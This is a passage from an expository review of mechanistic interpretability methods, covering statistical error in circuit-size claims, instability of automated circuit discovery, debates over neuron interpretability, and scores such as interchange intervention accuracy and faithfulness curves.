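|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.04 | 290 |
| 0.92 | 0.02 | 1,260 |
| 0.91 | 0.01 | 5,230 |
| 0.905 | 0.005 | 21,200 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the random error in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials.

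Practical methods need more trials than the minimum, particularly when they also have to find the best set among many. For GPT-2 small, whose best three heads succeed on 90.5% of sentence pairs, He and colleagues' method took a median of about 94,000 trials to confirm that three heads are enough at a threshold of 0.90. For the similar model whose best pair finished at 96.3%, it took about 530 to confirm that two are enough. The first claim took almost 180 times as many trials to establish, a difference that readers couldn't infer from the number of heads in each circuit.

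Some claims are too close to the threshold to settle with a reasonable number of trials. In tests on newer models, three claims at a threshold of 0.98 remained unresolved after 200,000 trials each, because the sets in question succeeded on 98.04% to 98.10% of the sentence pairs. When many circuits are checked, such claims also take up most of the trials. Among 1,199 true claims about Pythia-160m, the 1% that needed the most trials accounted for 54% of the minimum total. The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of trials will at best halve the share of claims left unresolved.

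Establishing an exact circuit size takes even more computation. A researcher can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that passes, but showing that nothing smaller is enough requires ruling out every head on its own and every pair. In the newer models where He and colleagues attempted it, ruling out the pairs took between 110,000 and 330,000 trials per model. Most pairs fail so clearly that a few trials are enough for each, but there are tens of thousands of pairs.

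### How often simple estimates are wrong

Researchers usually measure the success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it exceeds the threshold, instead of running tests of this kind. He and colleagues tested this practice on GPT-2 small and five similar models. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the true success rate of the best set, so the set actually failed. It still appeared to pass in 38% of estimates from 100 prompts and 16% of estimates from 2,000 prompts.

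Chance alone can produce error rates this high. A set of heads that succeeds on 89.5% of all prompts will succeed on more than 90 of 100 randomly chosen prompts about 39% of the time. Errors become more likely when researchers compare many sets and report the best, because the top-scoring set often just happened to do well on the sample. In a small recurrent network with 42 candidate sets, some of them close to the threshold, 59% of the time estimates from 100 trials per set supported a claim that was false by half a point. When all 42 sets were exactly at the threshold, so that none passed, at least one almost always appeared to pass.

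He and colleagues also tested 855 false claims about the ten Pythia-160m runs, each stating that one head fewer than the smallest sufficient set would be enough. Most were false by a wide margin. Estimates from 100 prompts supported the claims 12% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 3.1% of the time. For the 179 claims that were false by no more than two points, the figures were 38% and 15%. The success rates from the search that had proposed the sets were less reliable than the average estimate, supporting 151 of the 855 claims (18%), because they were measured on the same 256 prompts used to choose the sets. Testing the chosen sets on new prompts removes this bias, and some methods guarantee a limit on errors.

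These figures mean that 100 prompts are too few to distinguish a set that just passes from one that just fails. They do not mean that 38% of published circuits are wrong, because He and colleagues deliberately placed many of the claims close to the threshold.

### When thresholds are useful

The best defence of thresholds is that some decisions require them. A researcher who wants to ablate the induction heads needs a list of heads, and can't tell from a score of 0.27 alone whether to include one. The researcher can then choose the threshold based on its consequences.

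*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), for example, describes a way of training a model to use long texts better by comparing its normal answers with those it gives when its retrieval heads are switched off. Switching off too few heads leaves the two sets of answers too similar, while switching off too many turns the second set into incoherent repetition. In a preliminary test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 30 to 50 heads worked well, but performance collapsed beyond 60. The chosen threshold of 0.1 selects 40 heads to switch off.

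*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) defends its cut-off, the top 5% of heads, in a similar way. When the researchers disabled only the top 1%, the models could still retrieve a good deal of information from images. Disabling the top 10% made them repeat themselves much more, which suggests that the larger group included heads with other functions.

Both thresholds are reasonable for their purpose, but neither marks a natural boundary between retrieval heads and other heads. A different use or model could justify a different number. The same is true of Xu's limit of 50, which was chosen to capture the effect of an ablation in one model and also worked fairly well in others.

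Researchers can fix their thresholds before seeing the results, which stops them from choosing whichever threshold makes a circuit look complete. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how analysts' choices affect circuits, set its decision rules and thresholds before its main experiment and kept them even though one of its predictions failed. He and colleagues likewise recorded their claims about the newer models before testing them. A threshold fixed in advance is still just as arbitrary, and a mechanism can still fall right next to it.

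Researchers can also report results at several thresholds. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) repeats a comparison using the top 50 and top 100 heads to address concerns about its "arbitrary choice" of the top 20. A study by He and colleagues used seven thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.98. Agreement across thresholds shows that a conclusion does not depend on any single one, although a reader may still want to know about values in between.

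The most informative option is to report the measurement, its uncertainty and its distance from the threshold. *Contra-Analysis* (2022), a paper on scientific statistics, points out that a reader who has an interval estimate can apply any threshold without recalculating anything. Suppose a study reports that three heads succeed on 90.5% of prompts, with an interval from 89% to 92%. A reader can see that the set passes at a threshold of 85%, fails at 95% and is undecided at 90%. For circuit size, the equivalent is to list the best success rate for each number of heads. In GPT-2 small, the rates for one to four heads are 7%, 47%, 90.5% and 98.2%. From these, a reader can find the circuit size at any threshold up to 98% and see that most of the gain comes from the second and third heads.

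## Could the analyst be the reason a circuit looks incomplete?

Besides setting a threshold, an analyst searching for a circuit chooses which prompts to use, how to ablate a connection and how to measure the effect. Any of these choices can cause the analyst to miss parts of a mechanism that the network has in full, so the circuit looks partial when only the description is incomplete.

### How automated discovery works

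Wang and colleagues traced the Mary and John circuit largely by hand. Automated methods treat the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge links a component to a later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if you count each head's query, key and value inputs separately. A typical method has three steps:

1. **Score:** replace the activity on one edge with its activity on a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name, and record how much the output changes.
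2. **Average:** repeat this for many prompts and take the mean score of each edge.
3. **Cut:** keep the edges with the highest scores, up to a chosen number or down to a chosen score.

Exact scoring requires running the model separately for each edge on each prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once by multiplying the change in each edge's activity by the gradient, which is how steeply the output responds to a small change in that activity. Another method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and deletes an edge if removing it changes the output by less than a threshold.

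In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much noise enters at each step. They computed exact scores in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging reduces this noise, but the cut either includes or excludes each edge, so the remaining noise can change which edges are included. As an invented example, suppose a circuit has room for one more edge, and two candidates have true average scores of 0.100 and 0.095. If each score varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weaker edge will have the higher average in about 36% of 100-prompt samples. A large graph can have many edges this close to the cut.

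Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the circuit search each time. They measured overlap as the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Across three models and three tasks, two circuits from resampled data overlapped by 56% on average. The overlap was about 80% when they used paraphrased prompts instead. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap under resampling is at least 80%.

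The analyst's settings had even larger effects. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a later year, changing both the averaging rule and the type of ablation at once produced a circuit that overlapped with the original by only 9%. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, in which several explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Better estimates can reduce instability, but they cannot help an analyst choose between explanations that score equally well on the evaluation criteria. A circuit that changes from run to run could be a sign of either problem.

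### How much of the noise can a better method remove?

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proposes a more stable way of scoring edges. It starts from EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the edge's activity. The paper's method, CEAP, instead multiplies each step's gradient by the change in activity during that step.

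For example, suppose an edge's activity rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second. The output rises by 2 for each unit of activity up to 0.9, then stops responding. The edge's true effect is therefore 1.8. The two methods give different scores:

- **EAP-IG:** 1 × (2 + 0) / 2 = 1.0
- **CEAP:** (2 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 1.8

Wu and colleagues prove that when several branches simply add up, the type of score CEAP uses always ranks them by their true effects, while EAP-IG's may not. They also compared circuits from four random samples of 1,000 prompts, across four models and three tasks. The CEAP circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and were about as faithful. So part of the instability comes from the scoring method and can be fixed.

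The network may also be part of the reason a circuit looks incomplete. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. An average over both templates would blend two circuits and might describe neither well. Because a task can be phrased in endlessly many ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for it. Méloux and colleagues found 80% overlap with paraphrased prompts, which suggests that phrasing often changes the circuit less than it did here.

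The evaluation score can also make a good circuit look broken. Wu and colleagues use a score that divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect. On one prompt, the resulting error reached about 80, where 0 is perfect. Such extreme values usually occur when the full model's effect is close to zero, because dividing by such a small number turns even a small difference between the two effects into a large error.

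### Why backup components go missing

Standard searches are especially likely to miss backups. Suppose a network has two heads, A and B, either of which can produce the answer alone. ACDC starts with both heads working. It tests A first, sees no change because B is still there, and deletes A's connection. Now B has no backup, so ACDC keeps it. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. EAP does worse, because it scores each head while the other is intact, so neither appears to matter and it can miss both.

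*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes such arrangements as logic gates. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. Corrupting a clean run reveals the AND and ADDER connections, while restoring clean activity in a corrupted run reveals the OR and ADDER connections. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and label a connection AND if only the first finds it, OR if only the second does, and ADDER if both do.

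These labels were tested on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Removing one OR edge barely changed the output. Removing one AND edge did almost as much damage as removing two, while for ADDER edges the damage grew with the number removed. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, as you would expect of backups.

The combined search also found more of what the model relies on. When Chen and colleagues deleted its circuit from the model, performance fell further than when they deleted an equally large circuit found by a standard search. The results also varied less between runs. For circuits of 1,000 edges, two runs differed on average by about 22 fewer edges with ACDC and 90 fewer with a method that learns which edges to keep, a modest improvement for circuits of that size. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return similar numbers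 of edges. Otherwise, some ADDER edges will be mislabelled as AND or OR edges.

### Thousands of defensible settings

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale asked what this instability would mean for regulation. The EU AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. If a company used a circuit as evidence, would a second competent analyst with the same tool reach the same conclusion?

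Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small and the Mary and John task, varying seven choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every setting came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the preset threshold. The rest did not, so they yielded no claim to compare. The share lost this way ranged from 0.3% with one metric to 78% with another.

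A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers matter most and how many components take part. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The two most common claims contradicted each other, although they described the same model doing the same task. One, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and many components. The other, from 28.5%, was that it depends mainly on late layers and few components.

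Fixing one choice at a time shows where the disagreement comes from:

| What stays the same | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Circuit size matters far more than any single setting. It results from the threshold rule and ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Removing size from the wording of the claim as well lowers the last figure only to 27.1%, but that average includes the circuits of 5,000 edges or more, which all produced the same claim. Among smaller circuits of equal size, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed.

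Differences in circuit size also explain much of the study's low median overlap of 4%. If one circuit is 25 times as large as another, their overlap can't exceed 4%, even if the larger contains every edge of the smaller. By the study's counts, about 47% of the pairs differ in size by at least that much. The 4% is therefore weak evidence that the circuits describe different mechanisms.

The comparison with random circuits shows the same problem. Overall, random circuits of matching sizes look more stable than the discovered ones, disagreeing in 67.7% of pairs, because large random circuits touch every component and so always produce the same claim. With size held fixed, random circuits disagreed in 42.3% of pairs and discovered circuits in 27.5%. The discovered circuits carry information about the network, but not enough to settle which layers matter.

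Mahale proposes a test for claims in regulatory filings. A claim passes if at least a share 1 − α of all defensible settings produce it, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. At the loosest tolerance considered, 20%, the most common claim would fail, because it would need 80% of the settings and only 41.1% produced it. A regulator could apply this test without deciding which setting is correct. But the test measures agreement rather than truth, so a claim could pass because every setting shares the same flaw. A company could also make passing easier by listing fewer settings as defensible.

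The study covers one small model and one task, and larger models could give quite different figures. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m.

### Can many circuits describe one mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Mahale's. They studied a copying task in which a sequence of tokens repeats and the model has to output the token that came next the first time. They drew the tokens from four bands, based on how common they were in the training data, and added a mixed control group. They ran three ACDC searches for each of these five groups in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

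The circuits looked specialised because those from different bands overlapped by only 37% on average in Pythia-1.4b. To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in all five bands and added the edges found in only one. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the added edges came from and by 73 points on the others, so the apparently specialised edges were useful for all the bands. Interchange interventions on the full model supported this. In the four larger models, when activity from one band replaced activity from another, the output followed the source at least 94% of the time.

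These tests could have detected a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by using a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that the two methods used different components in six of the models. In those six, circuits for the same method worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts, but the edges specific to one method did not help with the other.

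The two studies compared different kinds of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one main search method with one threshold per model, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale included every circuit that passed the threshold rule, and the smallest were right only about 51% of the time. Some of Mahale's circuits differ because they describe the model poorly.

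Mahale's main reply to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits both succeeded or both failed on a prompt 60% of the time, almost exactly as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78% to 93% in the four larger models, which is roughly what unrelated mistakes would produce. Average accuracy in these models ranged from 88% to 96%. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79% of prompts. If each is right 96% of the time, they will agree on about 92%. The reported agreement is therefore compatible with a kappa near zero.

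Both findings can therefore be true. A network may have one mechanism for a task, while each search recovers an imperfect version that handles most prompts but fails on a different set of hard ones. Zhang and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their Mary and John circuits matched the model on nearly all its successes but on fewer than half of its mistakes. No one has yet tested whether the better circuits in Mahale's study share a core that accounts for most of their performance.

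The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' template circuits, because the evidence that they differ is mainly structural. But Wu and colleagues describe one case in which an intervention based on another prompt's circuit pushed the model towards the wrong verb form, which suggests that some of the differences matter.

Analysts can also make a circuit look more complete than it is. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised the accuracy of their shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

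### Turning disagreement into a score

If different settings give different circuits, a researcher can report how often each edge survives. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, does this by pruning the same graph with several combinations of thresholds. An edge's inclusion frequency is:

s(e) = number of settings in which edge e survives / number of settings tried

An edge that survives in six of nine settings has a score of 0.67. Parekh calls edges with a score of 1 the core, those with a score of at least 0.5 but below 1 contingent, and those below 0.5 noise.

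If each setting is simply stricter than the last, the edges that survive all of them are just those that survive the strictest. Parekh avoids this by combining strict limits on nodes with loose limits on edges, and vice versa.

In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least once. Parekh also copied node activity from one prompt to another and measured how far the output shifted towards the first prompt's answer. Copying the core's nodes produced 57% of the shift that came from copying the nodes of all the surviving edges. Copying random nodes, equal in number to the core's, produced 20%.

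A high inclusion frequency means only that an edge is robust to the settings tried. Parekh varied the pruning thresholds but not the graph, so an error in the original scores would affect every version. A low frequency doesn't show that an edge is noise. If repeated searches pick one of two backups at random, each will have a frequency of about 0.5, and a strict core will contain neither. For the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4b, a strict core of edges found in all five groups of prompts recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while edges found in at least three groups recovered nearly all of it.

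### Are the networks untidy, or the tools?

If better tools keep removing apparent disorder, the networks may have been tidy all along. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made this case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The usual view is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so individual neurons mix unrelated ones. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for this, partly because their tools were weak. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Cammarata warns that this figure depends on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job.

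The reaction was mixed. *MIT Technology Review*, as summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), reported several objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. Cammarata acknowledged that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, which is the main question for circuits.

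In November, Goodfire published more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the others, although some mixed unrelated roles. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

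Shone and Dunlap (2026), working with Anthropic, found similar evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John", which is part of the answer. Still, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

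*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a critical reply, tested how the Goodfire result changes with model size. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in its prediction error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire experiment had left one always-active expert untouched. If that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. These results challenge the claim that large models are sparse, but they don't test whether 90% of neurons have one main job.

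Even if that claim is right, it would not make circuits complete or unique. Two fully interpretable neurons can still be backups for each other, and a network can still use different neurons for different sentence templates. If a model needs 286,000 neurons to process one token, a circuit small enough to read must leave most of them out, and the analyst again has to choose which ones.

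## Can the degree to which a mechanism exists be measured on a continuous scale?

Researchers can avoid some of these choices by measuring how closely a circuit or an algorithm matches the network. Most of the scores run from 0 to 1. Networks with quite different mechanisms can all score 0.82, and an untrained network can too if the method is flexible enough. These scores can therefore seem more informative than a yes or no when they are not.

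### Interchange intervention accuracy

The most common score for an algorithm is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). To compute it, a researcher needs an algorithm written as a set of variables and a proposal for where the network holds each one. The usual example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results.

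To test whether certain neurons hold the first verdict, the researcher performs an interchange intervention on them and makes the same swap in the algorithm, which then compares the source's first verdict with the base's second one. The swap succeeds if the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

IIA = number of successful swaps / number of swaps tried

The success rate used by He and colleagues works the same way, with the source's answer as the prediction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input.

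IIA can be high even for neurons with no role in the task, because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged. If the researcher picks each shape at random from three, a pair matches one time in three, so the base and the source have different first verdicts in only 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases. In the other 5/9, the swap should not change the answer, so neurons with no role would score about 56% in an accurate network. They would score zero if the researcher counted only the swaps that should change the answer. The other swaps are worth reporting separately, because they can show that the neurons being tested carry information they shouldn't.

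### The choices behind a single number

IIA is a special case of a more general theory. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two agree under every corresponding intervention. Since exact agreement is rare, Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which measures how well they agree:

score = S[ Sim(network's result, algorithm's result) ], for interventions drawn from P

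Sim measures how similar or different two results are, P is the probability of trying each intervention, and S is a summary statistic. For IIA, Sim is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise, and S is the mean.

An example from the same paper shows how much these choices matter. One program adds whole numbers, and a simpler one adds only multiples of ten. The comparison rounds every number down to the nearest ten. For 23 + 45, the full program gives 68, which rounds to 60, and the simpler one gives 20 + 40 = 60. For 27 + 45, the full program gives 72, which rounds to 70, but the simpler one still gives 60, an error of 10. This error occurs whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible combinations, so the average error is 4.5.

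With a different measure or set of test inputs, the same two programs look better or worse. Their largest error is 10, they agree exactly on 55% of sums, and they agree perfectly if the test contains no sums that carry. Geiger and colleagues mention an earlier definition that uses the largest error and so needs no probabilities. It suits a claim that the network never differs much from the algorithm, but a single unusual input can determine the result.

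### Two networks that score 0.82

Suppose networks A and B both have an IIA of 0.82 on a task with two possible answers, where every swap should change the answer. In network A, swaps succeed with every source for 82% of base inputs and with no source for the rest. In network B, swaps succeed with 82% of sources for every base input. If the researcher tries each base input with only one source, both networks produce about 82 successes and 18 failures per 100 inputs.

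Testing each input with several sources would distinguish the two networks. With 50 sources per input, 82 of A's 100 inputs would score 100% and 18 would score 0%, while nearly all of B's would score between 70% and 95%. Two sources per input would be enough, because both swaps on an input always have the same outcome in A, but only about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²) in B.

The researcher also needs a baseline for chance. If a swap only scrambled the network's activity, the predicted answer might still appear about half the time. A third network, C, could then score 0.82 by following the algorithm on 64% of inputs and producing random answers on the other 36% (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82).

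| Network | Scores of 100 individual inputs | Standard deviation of those scores | Two swaps on one input have the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 at 100%, 18 at 0% | 0.38 | 100% |
| B | All at 82% | 0 | 70% |
| C | 64 at 100%, 36 at 50% | 0.24 | 82% |

These are the true values. With 50 sources per input, sampling noise alone would give B a standard deviation of about 0.05.

The guessing baseline would be near 50% on the 18 inputs where A fails, so a score of 0% means that the swap reliably leaves the answer unchanged. On those inputs, the network probably holds the information elsewhere or uses another method.

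B's failures also need to be broken down by source. If the same 18% of sources fail with every base, the network does not compute the variable properly on those inputs, and B's mechanism, like A's, works only on certain inputs. If the failures are scattered across sources, the signal may be too weak to change the answer reliably.

Because of this difference, A and B can score differently on new data. If the inputs that A fails on became twice as common, A's score would fall to 64%, while B's would stay at 82%.

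### Areas under the faithfulness curve

For a circuit, the corresponding score is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that recovers none of the behaviour scores 0, and one that matches the network scores 1.

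Faithfulness depends on how many edges the circuit has, and therefore on a threshold. To stop the threshold from affecting comparisons between discovery methods, Mueller and colleagues use each method to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges. They plot faithfulness against size and compute two areas. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and lower is better.

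The two can disagree because a circuit can outperform the whole network if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. The invented curves below, which use fewer sizes, show the effect.

| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness, method P | Faithfulness, method Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
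| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

To find the area, multiply the width of each interval by the average height at its two ends, then add the results. For method P:

CPR = (0.1 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 1.1) + (0.5 × 1.1) = 0.99

CMD = (0.1 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.17

Method Q has a CPR of 0.89 and a CMD of 0.11. Method P is therefore better at finding components that help with the task, while Q's circuits behave more like the network.

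The curve itself is more informative than either area, because both areas depend mostly on large circuits. Half the width of the graph lies between 50% and 100% of the edges, where a circuit is far too big to understand, and only a tenth lies below 10%. If method P reached a faithfulness of 0.9 instead of 0.6 with 10% of the edges, its CPR would rise by only 0.03, although the circuit would be much more useful.

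A low CPR is also ambiguous, because the method may have missed the circuit or the network may spread the computation over many edges. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a model to contain a known circuit for the Mary and John task, so they could check directly whether each method found the right edges.

### Soft circuits

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids drawing a boundary around the circuit. A soft circuit gives every edge e a score:

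c(e) = average of [ L(network without e) − L(intact network) ]

L measures performance on the task, so c(e) is the average change in L when the researcher ablates edge e. To test whether a model uses the same mechanism throughout a task, Sun divides the task into subtasks and computes a soft circuit for each. Sun ranks each circuit's edges by score and calculates the correlation between the rankings for each pair of subtasks, which is 1 if the edges are in the same order. The model counts as stable if the average correlation exceeds a chosen level for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

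Sun applied this to Gemma-2-2B, which has over 79,000 edges, on 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in how many digits each number had. Soft circuits for problems with a longer first number differed from those for problems with a longer second number. Accuracy also differed, sometimes by more than 20%. A model with a general method for addition should do equally well in either order.

Rankings ignore effect sizes, which is a drawback for studying partial mechanisms. Suppose three edges have effects of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on short sums but only 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 on long ones. The rank correlation is 1, although the mechanism is ten times weaker on long sums.

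A low correlation can also mislead, because different edges may perform the same computation, as in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits. Soft circuits also score edges one at a time, so they tend to miss backups. They describe sensitivity to inputs but guarantee nothing about new ones, whereas *Certified Circuits* (2026) gives a way to prove that particular components would stay in the circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset.

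### Interpretations with a bounded error

Another approach is to limit the error on every input. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) calls an algorithm an η-faithful interpretation of a circuit if it abstracts the circuit and its output differs from the circuit's by at most η across the task's inputs. A similar limit would clearly separate the invented networks A and B. If an input's error is the share of its swaps that fail, the largest error is 1 for A and 0.18 for B.

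An interpretation that explains nothing can easily have a small η. Every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, and a one-step model that maps inputs straight to outputs is also a perfectly faithful interpretation of the circuit. Sun and Toneva therefore also define interpretive compression, which measures how much two networks can differ while both count as implementing the interpretation. The one-step model has the highest possible compression because any circuit with the right outputs counts as implementing it.

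They also propose a graded score, congruity, for whether two networks share an interpretation, which doesn't require knowing what that interpretation is. To compute it, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether the network's internal activity is closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. Congruity is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if this happens only half the time.

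Sun and Toneva tested congruity on transformers hand-coded to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the Mary and John task, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The score can detect broad similarities between methods, but a score of 0.43 does not mean that two networks share 43% of an algorithm.

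### Can a flexible mapping match any algorithm?

A score for an algorithm also depends on where the researcher looks for its variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) makes explicit that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a particular alignment between the two. A variable rarely has its own set of neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map that converts the network's activity into new coordinates. They replace some of these coordinates with their values from another input, then convert the result back. In the standard method, distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation.

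Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network that solves a task perfectly matches any algorithm for that task. One of the main assumptions is that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer. A complicated enough map can then work like a lookup table, converting each combination of inputs into activity that produces whatever answer the algorithm predicts, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

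Unlike the proof, the experiments included networks that could not do the task. On hierarchical equality, a small network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80% with the most complex map, about the same as the invented networks above. On the Mary and John task, untrained language models reached an IIA of 100%. With an eight-layer map, Pythia-410M scored close to 100% throughout training, although it did not begin to learn the task until around step 3,000.

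The simplest reply is to restrict the map. When it was restricted to rotations, Pythia-410M's score followed its real performance much more closely and came near 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively convincing, but admit they can't justify the restriction formally. The score with rotations was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may add something the network lacks.

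A better safeguard is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The flexible map had learned particular names rather than how the model handles names in general.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, since the map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. A map that relies on states that don't occur in the network's normal operation is unlikely to help predict this.

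They also discuss a case that matters for partial mechanisms, in which a network follows the equality algorithm except on one pair of shapes, which it wrongly treats as a match. An algorithm with this exception written in would fit the network perfectly and so score higher than the plain algorithm. The plain algorithm may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler and lets us call the exception a mistake.

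### Why linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. In a simplified version of the argument, a language model makes the next verb singular if a quantity n is negative and plural if n is positive. Another quantity, g, represents the subject's gender, with −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", but does not affect the output. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each.

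A linear map can describe this activity with the coordinates g and n − g, which are (−1, 0) for "the man" and (+1, −2) for "the woman". Copying the first coordinate from "the woman" into the run on "the man" gives (+1, 0). Converting back gives n = 0 + 1 = +1, so the model produces a plural verb. The swap makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, although g has no effect.

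Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It joins two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. They found one for this gender rule in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates.

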